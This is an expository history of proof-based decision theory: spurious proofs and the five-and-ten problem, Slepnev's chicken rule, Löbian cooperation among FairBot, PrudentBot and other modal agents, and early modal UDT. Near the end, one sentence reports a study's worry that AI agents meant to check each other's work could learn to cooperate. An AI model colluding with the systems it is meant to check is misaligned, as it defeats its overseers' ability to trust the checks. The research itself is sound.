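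In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the possible outcomes are 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. The agent first checks whether PA proves that one-boxing yields 1,001,000, and then whether PA proves that two-boxing does. If PA proved either statement, the agent would take that action and get 1,000,000 or 1,000 instead, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, it proves neither. The agent moves on to 1,000,000, finds a proof that one-boxing yields this amount, and takes one box.

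### The five-and-ten problem

A proof-searching agent that looks for proofs in some other order can fail at a much easier problem. It can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its utility is the value of the bill:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10
```

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and describes an agent that fails because of one. A separate program, Q, searches for a proof of one particular sentence and gives it to the agent if it finds one. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem on its own.

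Let that sentence, P, be "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". (Slepnev's sentence has "at most 5" in place of 0, which makes no difference to the argument.) P can mention A, which runs on the output of Q, which in turn searches for P, because quining lets the definitions refer to one another. Then:

1. PA ⊢ □P → A() = 5. If P has a proof, Q finds it, and the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
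2. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of U.
3. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). An agent that returns 5 doesn't return 10, and an arrow with a false left side is true.
4. PA ⊢ A() = 5 → P, from 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □P → P, from 1 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ P, by Löb's theorem.

So P has a proof. Q finds it, and the agent takes the five. P is also true, because the agent never takes the ten, which makes the premise of P's second half false. The agent made no logical mistake, and every sentence it relied on is a theorem of a sound theory.

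Line 3 works because P expresses a counterfactual with the logical arrow. None of the six lines depends on the ten-dollar bill being worth ten dollars, so they would still prove P if it were worth a million, and the agent would still take the five.

Line 1 places the strongest requirement on the agent. It holds because Q searches only for a proof of P, and PA can verify this from the code. An agent that runs its own search acts on the first proof it finds, which might be of P′, "10 yields 10, and 5 yields 0". If PA could prove that the agent would act on any proof of P and on any proof of P′, the same argument would prove both sentences, and PA would be inconsistent. Line 1 can therefore hold for P only if PA can prove something about the order of the search.

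*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) makes this condition explicit. Its derivation twice infers "the agent finds the proof" from "there is a proof". Those inferences work in PA only if PA can prove, for instance, that any proof of "10 yields 0" would come before every proof that 10 yields something else. So an agent can do worse by having more information about its own search.

A limit on proof length doesn't remove the problem. Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of bounded length, so with a generous enough limit the spurious proof can still exist. The outcome then depends on whether the agent finds it before the natural proof, which follows from the code of U. Slepnev imagines adding a long, pointless calculation to the branch of U for the ten, just before it returns 10. This lengthens the natural proof that taking the ten yields 10, but hardly changes the length of the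 spurious proof, which doesn't use that branch. A designer who had the agent look first at actions with shorter proofs, a reasonable way to save time, could cause this failure by accident. If the long branch returned 0 instead, the same agent might correctly take the five, but it would do so because of the spurious proof.

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap if its limit on proof length is high enough. It finishes its search before acting and then takes the action with the highest utility it has proved, so a false theorem that taking the 10 yields 0 does no harm once the agent has also proved that it yields 10. If the natural route to that second proof is longer than the limit, the agent may never prove that the 10 is worth taking.

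A reader of the 2010 post had described the same failure in an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, but the agent is 99% confident that if it takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are now true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1. So we can't identify a good source of probabilities just by checking how much confidence it places in false sentences. A wrong evaluation that keeps the agent from taking an action in this way is a spurious counterfactual, whether or not the agent uses proofs.

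### Looking for a test of spuriousness

The discussion under Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) contains several attempts to recognise spurious proofs by their form and discard them. One reader suggested rejecting "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q outright. This fits the examples, since the bad theorems about the ten come from proofs that the agent won't take the ten. But Slepnev answered that he could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which would expose the test to Löbian traps. A proof that the agent behaves well would have to rely on the details of the order in which the agent lists proofs, and he didn't know how to reason about those in general.

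Another suggestion was to assume that the agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. But suppose two copies of an agent both intend to defect, and each has an independent 1% chance of picking a move at random. If one cooperates, it did so at random, and the other has almost certainly defected. Cooperation then looks bad for the same reason it does under CDT. To avoid this, the copies' random moves would have to be correlated, which Slepnev thought unrealistic.

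### The chicken rule

The solution Slepnev published in December 2011 leaves the proofs alone and changes what the agent does with them. He had just become a research associate of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. The main idea came from Nesov, who had put it this way that April: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's agent has a halting oracle and follows three steps:

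1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule: if the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe".

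In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves from the code of U that taking the ten yields 10. Suppose PA also proved that taking the ten yields 0. U can't return both numbers, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. By step 1 the agent would then take the ten, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove that taking the ten yields 0. The same reasoning rules out every wrong value for either action, so step 2 finds 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and the agent takes the ten.

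The rule breaks the earlier derivation at line 1. Suppose the agent checks for a proof of "A() ≠ 10" before anything else. A proof of P would yield a proof of that statement, so the agent would return 10, U would return 10, and P would be false. PA now proves □P → ¬P instead of □P → P, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

If PA is sound, the rule never takes effect, because step 1 never finds a proof. One reader proposed instead striking out any action that PA rules out and choosing among the others. With that rule, if PA proved that the agent takes the five, only the five would be left, and the agent would take it without comparing it with anything. Someone replying under the post called this fatalist decision-making.

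With the chicken rule, PA can't prove which action the agent takes. A proof that it takes the ten would also prove that it doesn't take the five, and step 1 would then apply. We can prove that it takes the ten only if we assume that PA is sound, for example by working in ZFC, the standard theory of sets. The agent is still deterministic, but its action depends on certain searches finding nothing, which PA can't prove. The chicken rule also lets Slepnev define "optimal" relative to a formal system. If the system proves a utility for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest utility.

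Some readers wondered whether an oracle could be used on programs that call an oracle. Slepnev explained that the agent uses the oracle only to check whether a search for a proof would ever stop, and that this search doesn't call the oracle. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) restates the construction without programs, describing the agents as formulas of PA that in general no program can compute.

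### Soundness and consistency

Slepnev first wrote that Peano arithmetic (PA) would be inconsistent if the agent took an action that PA proves it won't take. A reader pointed out that this shows only that PA would be unsound. Whether the argument needs to assume that PA is consistent or that it is sound depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions.

If the agent checks the ten first, PA's consistency is enough to rule out a proof of "A() ≠ 10". If PA proved that statement, it could also prove that the proof exists, and therefore that the agent returns 10, which is a contradiction.

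Suppose instead that the agent checks the five first, finds no proof that it won't take the five, and then finds a proof that it won't take the ten. It takes the ten. PA can verify that the second proof exists but can't verify that the first search found nothing. So PA could prove, falsely, that the first search succeeded and the agent took the five. A reader worked out that PA would then be consistent but would prove its own inconsistency. Hardly anyone believes PA does this, but to rule it out we have to assume more than PA's consistency.

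Best-to-worst search needs no separate chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action a, then by the principle of explosion it would also prove that a yields the best outcome on the list. The search checks that outcome first, so it would return either a, which would make PA unsound, or another action that PA proves to yield the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that either the agent gets the best outcome or there is no action PA proves it won't take. They name consistency as the assumption, but the argument also needs soundness, which is a stronger assumption, because the search may consider another action before a.

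### Why the order of search matters

Benson-Tilsen, then a MIRI research associate, asked what happens to agents that have no chicken rule and try the possible utilities in some other order. For each action, the agent goes through a list of utilities, asks the oracle about each in turn, and stores the first one PA proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility, breaking ties in favor of the action that comes later on its list of actions.

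Here u(a) is the utility that action a would bring according to the code of U, and f(a) is the first utility the agent checks for a. The agent always stores either u(a) or f(a). If PA proves any false value for a, it also proves the true one, so it proves that the agent doesn't take a. It then proves every conditional about what follows from taking a, including the one with f(a). The agent checks that one first, so it stores f(a).

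Now suppose the agent tries the value 5 first for taking the five and the value 0 first for taking the ten. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent stores 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it takes the five. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if "A() ≠ 10" is provable, then A() ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 10, so the agent takes the five.

Benson-Tilsen's main theorem gives the agent's action for any number of available actions and any order of search, using only the values of u and f. For the five-and-ten problem, with the ten second on the list of actions, the theorem implies that the agent takes the five exactly when u(5) and f(5) are both greater than f(10).

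| First utility tried for the five | First utility tried for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the five |
| 10 | 0 | the five |
| 0 | 0 | the ten |
| 0 | 10 | the ten |
| 10 | 10 | the ten |

In the third row the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves, by another Löbian argument, that the agent doesn't take the five, so the agent stores 0 for the five and takes the ten.

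An agent that doesn't know in advance what the actions are worth can guarantee the best result only by trying the highest possible utility first for every action. If the action with the lowest f has an f below some possible utility y, the agent never takes that action in a world where another action yields y, however good the first action is. Trying the highest utility first has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent won't take a, the agent would store the highest possible utility for a. Benson-Tilsen summarises the result as "playing chicken is the only way to win". The theorem covers only this class of agents, which have an oracle and a search order they can reason about. Benson-Tilsen describes it as some small evidence that the rule may be unavoidable for agents that know everything their beliefs imply.

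### Doing without the oracle

Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) gives a version of the chicken rule that an ordinary program can follow. In Newcomb's problem, the natural proofs have a known maximum length L. A spurious proof of length L or less that one-boxing yields 0 could be combined with the natural proof that it yields 1,000,000 to prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The combined proof would be at most a few steps longer than 2L. So the agent first checks all proofs up to slightly more than 2L and takes any action that one of them rules out. If PA is sound, no spurious proof of length L or less can exist, and the agent finds the natural ones first.

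The designer has to know L, though. A commenter noted that changing the length of the check changes the agent's code, which could change the length of proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed that this could happen, but not in his example, where the proofs use only the code of the world. Slepnev had made a similar complaint about his own 2010 agent, whose limit on proof length was a "magic constant" that nobody could work out from the world program alone.

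Nesov compares the rule to the standard proof that no program can decide whether every program halts. In that proof, a program runs the supposed decider on itself and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. An agent can use the same trick to prevent its own theory from proving which action it will take, while still allowing the theory to prove the action's consequences. In the prisoner's dilemma, PA must not prove "A cooperates" before the agent decides, but it may prove "if A cooperates, its twin cooperates", which is what the agent needs.

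### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen showed that no alternative to the chicken rule would work for these agents, but was still dissatisfied with it. An agent that follows the rule seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. This matters because the main practical argument for UDT had been that an agent using it should have no reason to rewrite itself.

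The chicken rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, where EDT's division by zero returns if the agent is certain it won't take an action. The obvious remedy is for the agent to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in the framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this might only force the probability to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Researchers later turned to short proofs and uncertainty about logic instead, and the Troll Bridge problem showed that the chicken rule can itself make an agent miss a good outcome.

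Even where the rule works, it only excludes false theorems and can't supply missing true ones. Slepnev's agent gives up in step 2 if there is any action for which PA proves no utility. He expected the agent to succeed in roughly the "fair" problems, where the result depends only on what the agent does, not how it decides. The method also doesn't explain counterfactuals in general. An agent can get the wrong answer if it uses the method to evaluate the options of another program, such as one that always returns the same action.

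A different problem arises when the predictor in Newcomb's problem has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out the prediction by running the predictor's code, so the contents of the box look fixed to it and it takes both boxes. The predictor therefore has to predict two-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000. Nesov suggested that the agent should apply the chicken rule to the prediction too, and take both boxes if it proves early on that the predictor expects one-boxing. This might stop the agent from working out the prediction before it sees that the prediction depends on its choice. He left a proof that this works as an open problem.

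Games between different programs were harder. Slepnev's proof carries over to the prisoner's dilemma when both players run the same algorithm, but in 2011 he said he had no good solution for other cases. He had explained the difficulty under his 2010 post. To prove that an agent will cooperate, one has to prove that it won't find a proof that defecting yields a higher utility. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would find such a proof. Neither player can therefore rule this out without proving that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that.

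## 2013 to 2014: modal agents and cooperation by proof

At a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, six researchers, including Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, took up the case that Slepnev had left open, a prisoner's dilemma between two different programs. Barasz and colleagues published the results in January 2014. In their version, each player is a program that receives the other's source code before it moves. The programs play once, with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

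### Program equilibrium

Game theorists had studied such games since the 1980s. Choosing which program to submit is itself a move in a larger game. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one while the other player's stayed the same. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium of this kind. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already found a better one, which uses a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot:

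```
def CliqueBot(X):
    if X is the source code of CliqueBot: return C
    else: return D
```

CliqueBot can refer to its own source code by quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which means it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

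CliqueBot recognises only exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program's code makes two otherwise identical copies defect. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails, because two programs that both try this will simulate each other forever.

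### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof of what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent is written. X(Y) denotes the move that program X makes against program Y.

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    else: return D
```

If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent does too. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This result is hard to work out because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither will find a proof and both will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of the question of what two FairBots do, and at first none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument.

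If the two programs are identical, this follows at once. PA proves that if "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and Löb's theorem removes the "if". Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that works for two differently written FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". Then:

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
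2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The programs can cooperate without sharing a programming language or even a formal theory. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with one that searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two theories contradict each other, but both include every theorem of PA, and the argument for cooperation needs only PA.

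Mutual defection would also be consistent with what each FairBot is designed to do. Two FairBots cooperate instead because each defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same Löbian argument with the moves swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot.

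They also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping C and D throughout turns each program into the other. In a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

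FairBot avoids the obstacle that stopped Slepnev because it cooperates when a proof search succeeds, whereas his agents depended on a search failing. Whenever a PA proof exists, PA can prove that it exists.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. This may sound like decency if CooperateBot is thought of as a person, which Barasz and colleagues warn against. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues grant that a virus able to predict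 its host and mutate accordingly would be different, and that one might well negotiate with it.

PrudentBot adds a check that CooperateBot fails. DefectBot is the program that always defects.

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D": return C
    else: return D
```

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

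The DefectBot check uses PA+1 because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate only if it found a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so no such proof exists if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that FairBot finds no such proof and defects. It also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

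PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, so PA can prove that the DefectBot check passes. As before, each program then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so Löb's theorem applies.

### Modal agents

Write FB(X) for the sentence "FairBot cooperates with X", PB(X) for the same sentence about PrudentBot, and so on. Write ⊥ for a contradiction, so that ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. Then the two programs come down to two formulas:

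FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The last box expresses the check in PA+1, since proving something in PA+1 amounts to proving in PA that it follows from PA's consistency.

A modal agent is an agent whose move depends on such a formula. Precisely, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank less than k and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

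X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

The formula may use only the box and the ordinary logical connectives, and each of its inputs must be inside a box. A modal agent can therefore respond only to what is provable about its opponent's moves against itself and against a few simpler agents, not to the moves themselves or to the opponent's code. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it defects against a rewritten copy of itself that behaves identically.

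When two modal agents meet, each one's formula refers to the other's move, so it isn't obvious that there is a definite outcome. If programs could respond directly to each other's moves, some pairs would not have one. A program that copied its opponent's move could either cooperate or defect with itself, and would have no consistent move against a program that did the opposite of its opponent.

The boxes prevent this, by a theorem of provability logic. The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb, and anything it proves about the box is also provable in PA, whatever arithmetical sentences replace its variables. The fixed-point theorem says that if p occurs in φ(p) only inside boxes, there is a formula ψ without p such that

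GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ),

and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. Substituting one agent's formula into the other's gives an equation of the form p ↔ φ(p), where p is "X cooperates with Y". The theorem provides exactly one solution, up to equivalence, so the outcome depends only on the agents' formulas. For FairBot against an exact copy, the equation is p ↔ □p, and its solution is simply "true".

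Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot must refer to some other agent, as PrudentBot refers to DefectBot. Suppose X has rank 0, so that it considers only what is provable about its opponent's move against X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X cannot distinguish the two and must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

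### Working out a match

The outcome of a match can be calculated without finding any proofs, using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and upward. CooperateBot cooperates and DefectBot defects in every world. Logical connectives have their usual meaning within each world, and □P holds in a world if P holds in every lower-numbered world.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed claim holds there, even □⊥. This world represents the supposition that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. From world 1 on, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. As we go up, any formula without variables eventually settles on one truth value, and we can read off from that value what the agents actually do. PA proves the formula if it holds at every world, and PA+n proves it if it holds from world n on.

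PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other at every world. PrudentBot's second box contains the claim ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB), which depends on FairBot's move against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot where □DB(FB) holds, which is only at world 0 because DefectBot never cooperates. The claim therefore holds at every world, since its premise is false at world 0 and its conclusion is true at all the others. FairBot always passes PrudentBot's check, so each program cooperates at a world if the other cooperates at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so both cooperate there. They then cooperate at world 1 because both cooperate at world 0, and the same reasoning applies at each higher world.

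Against CooperateBot, the claim inside the second box is ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB). CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so ¬CB(DB) is always false and the claim holds only at world 0. The box still holds at world 1, because only world 0 is below it, but it fails from world 2 on, so PrudentBot defects from there on.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
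| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PA-only PrudentBot against FairBot | C | D | D |
| FairBot against PA-only PrudentBot | C | C | D |

The last two rows show a version of PrudentBot that runs both checks in PA. Its second box contains ¬FB(DB), which is false at world 0, so the box fails at every world above 0. PrudentBot therefore defects against FairBot, and FairBot then defects too.

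A computer can do all of this, and two of the authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results. Duclaux and colleagues cite A. M. Berns's 2026 formalization of modal agents in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

### Is PrudentBot the best modal agent?

No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot might still be the best modal agent in some weaker sense and found several obstacles.

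TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore rewards agents for cooperating with DefectBot, a mistake that PrudentBot avoids. More generally, if two modal agents ever play differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Any useful notion of "best" must therefore allow that some opponents will punish an agent for doing well against others.

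JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It contains a fixed reference to FairBot's code where FairBot refers to its own code. A program that cooperates only with that exact FairBot can exploit JustBot, because JustBot finds the proof and cooperates while the program defects. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically against every opponent, and modal agents always treat two such programs alike. Testing an agent only against modal agents can therefore miss a serious weakness.

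WaitFairBot is really a family of agents, one for each number K. With □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, its formula is

WFB(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB)).

WaitFairBot defects up to world K. Above that, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates at every lower world from K on. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every world from some world n on. WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot up to world K, so if K is at least n, the agent is already defecting at world K, the first world WaitFairBot checks, and both end up defecting. A FairBot that searches for proofs in a stronger theory, PA+m, cooperates with WaitFairBot if m is greater than K, but for every m there is a WaitFairBot with a larger K.

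Barasz and colleagues thought PrudentBot was good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since they did not expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. They did not know how to formalize this judgment.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above may search for a proof forever, so it isn't an ordinary program. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, could in principle run on a computer because it stops after checking all proofs up to k characters long. Critch used a bounded version of Löb's theorem to determine whether two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate.

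Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Then:

**If a theory proves that □₍f(k)₎ p(k) → p(k) for every k, there is a number k̂ such that it proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.**

Here f can be any computable function that grows fast enough, and Critch expects that for practical proof systems, any function that grows faster than log k will be enough. To apply the theorem to FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and let f(k) = k. The theorem's premise follows from FairBot's code, so two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

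The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f but faster than log k. Löb's argument gives a single proof, of some fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Applying this result to a particular k adds about log k characters, because the number k has to be written down. For large enough k, the whole proof of ψ(k) is therefore shorter than g(k) characters. This satisfies the condition inside ψ(k), so p(k) follows. The proof doesn't require writing out the endless chain of proofs about proofs that makes mutual defection seem inevitable.

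Critch also proved that two different programs cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Both need large enough limits on their proof searches, and these limits must grow with the length of the opponent's code.

No one yet knows how large k has to be, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues fixed one concrete proof system and checked the full argument in Lean, including a step Critch had assumed about how efficiently the system can verify its own proofs. Their result shows that a threshold exists for that system but doesn't give its value.

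PrudentBot is more difficult. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. But if both of PrudentBot's checks have the same limit k, the DefectBot check requires a proof of at most k characters that another search of length k finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that if such short proofs exist, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and otherwise it defects against both. Proving that they exist would also settle an open question in logic about how briefly a theory can prove that none of its own proofs up to a given length ends in a contradiction. PA+1 removed the need for such short proofs in unbounded agents, but here a designer can only raise the limit on the DefectBot check.

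### Other programs that cooperate

Programs can also simulate each other without an endless regress if they sometimes act without running a simulation. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise it runs its opponent's code and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every program above it copies that move.

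Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that this program and the original FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates, and the simulating program copies it. Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. PrudentBot also reaches mutual cooperation with both programs, as long as its DefectBot check tolerates the small chance that the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

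The same result covers CIMCIC, a program that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced in 2022. CIMCIC cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Relying on this conditional is safe, as it was for Slepnev's 2010 agent, because CIMCIC makes the premise true by acting on the proof.

Its counterpart DIMCID has no such protection. DIMCID defects if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough search limit, it defects against every program. Write p for "DIMCID defects" and q for "its opponent defects". Then DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, and leaving out the length limits, the argument goes:

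1. PA ⊢ p → (¬p → q), because an arrow with a false premise is true.
2. PA ⊢ □p → □(¬p → q), from 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(¬p → q) → p, from the code of DIMCID.
4. PA ⊢ □p → p, from 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ p, by Löb's theorem.

DIMCID finds a valid proof that CooperateBot would defect if DIMCID cooperated. The proof does not use the opponent's code, and the statement is true only because DIMCID defects. Fallenstein and Slepnev had found spurious proofs of this kind in proof-based UDT.

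### From winning a game to making decisions

The main result for decision theory is that two programs can both cooperate without being copies and without either affecting the other. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, printing their moves at the same time. As with the identical twins, CDT recommends defecting, although no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

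PrudentBot also partly evaluates an action it won't take. To see whether defecting would be safe, it checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects, instead of supposing that its own code returns D. This avoids a logical counterfactual but assumes that the opponent would treat a defecting PrudentBot the same way. It might not, and TrollBot shows that an opponent's choice can depend on DefectBot in an unusual way.

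Barasz and colleagues say their results don't yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the bounded versions might need infeasibly long computations. Later work relaxes some of these conditions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write Python programs that receive each other's code, and populations of these models reach approximate program equilibria.

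Duclaux and colleagues study programs that get only a signal about which program they face. In one experiment with eight possible programs, each program cooperates only if it is at least 80% confident that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. When the signal removes 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium is mutual defection, and at 48% full cooperation becomes possible. They consider such cooperation dangerous when the programs are AI agents meant to check each other's work.

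The prisoner's dilemma is also unusually simple, because there is only one outcome that both players would obviously want to agree on. In a game with several such outcomes, programs modeled on FairBot and PrudentBot would also have to choose which one to aim for, and the proofs don't help them choose. The problem is even harder for three programs that must agree by majority on how to split a prize.

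FairBot's code contains no payoffs, so it would play the same way even if mutual cooperation were the worst outcome for both players. Its designers knew the game and chose a rule that does well in it. An agent facing an arbitrary decision problem would have to find such a rule for itself, and MIRI's researchers next used provability logic to define such an agent, called modal UDT.

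## 2014 to 2015: updateless decision theory in provability logic

In late 2014 Slepnev showed how to write proof-based UDT in the provability logic that describes modal agents. His post is cousin_it (2017), *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, cited by his username and the date the AI Alignment Forum now gives it. Fallenstein, LaVictoire and others developed the idea, which they called modal UDT, on MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

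### From a program to a formula

*From halting oracles to modal logic* translates a small example. The world pays 10 for action a1 and 5 for action a2, and the agent uses a halting oracle to find out what PA proves:

```
def U():
    if A() == a1: return 10
    else: return 5

def A():
    if Provable("A() == a1 → U() == 10"): return a1
    if Provable("A() == a2 → U() == 10"): return a2
    return a2
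```

Let a be the sentence "A returns a1" and u the sentence "U returns 10". From the code, PA proves

u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u).

The formula for the agent is short because the agent returns a1 if its first search succeeds and a2 otherwise, whatever the other search finds.

We can solve the two equations by substituting a for u, which gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so □(a → a) is true, and a is equivalent to "true". The agent therefore returns a1 and gets 10. The substitution is valid inside the box because PA proves that a and u are equivalent. It wouldn't be enough for both to be true. *A primer on provability logic* explains that provably equivalent formulas are interchangeable anywhere.

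If the payoffs are swapped so that a2 yields 10, the equations become u ↔ ¬a and a ↔ □(a → ¬a), and the latter simplifies to a ↔ □¬a. Its solution is □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent. We can check this on the chain of worlds, where a is true at world 0 because every boxed claim holds there, and false at every higher world because ¬a fails at world 0. PA is consistent, so the agent returns a2 and gets 10, but PA can't prove that it does.

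The chicken rule is implicit in the equation a ↔ □¬a. With the original payoffs, by contrast, PA proves that the agent returns a1, so it also proves the spurious conditional "if A returns a2, U returns 10". The conditional is harmless because the agent already gets 10. Fallenstein pointed out in a comment to cousin_it that the method allows spurious conditionals only in such cases.

### A decision problem with a place for the agent

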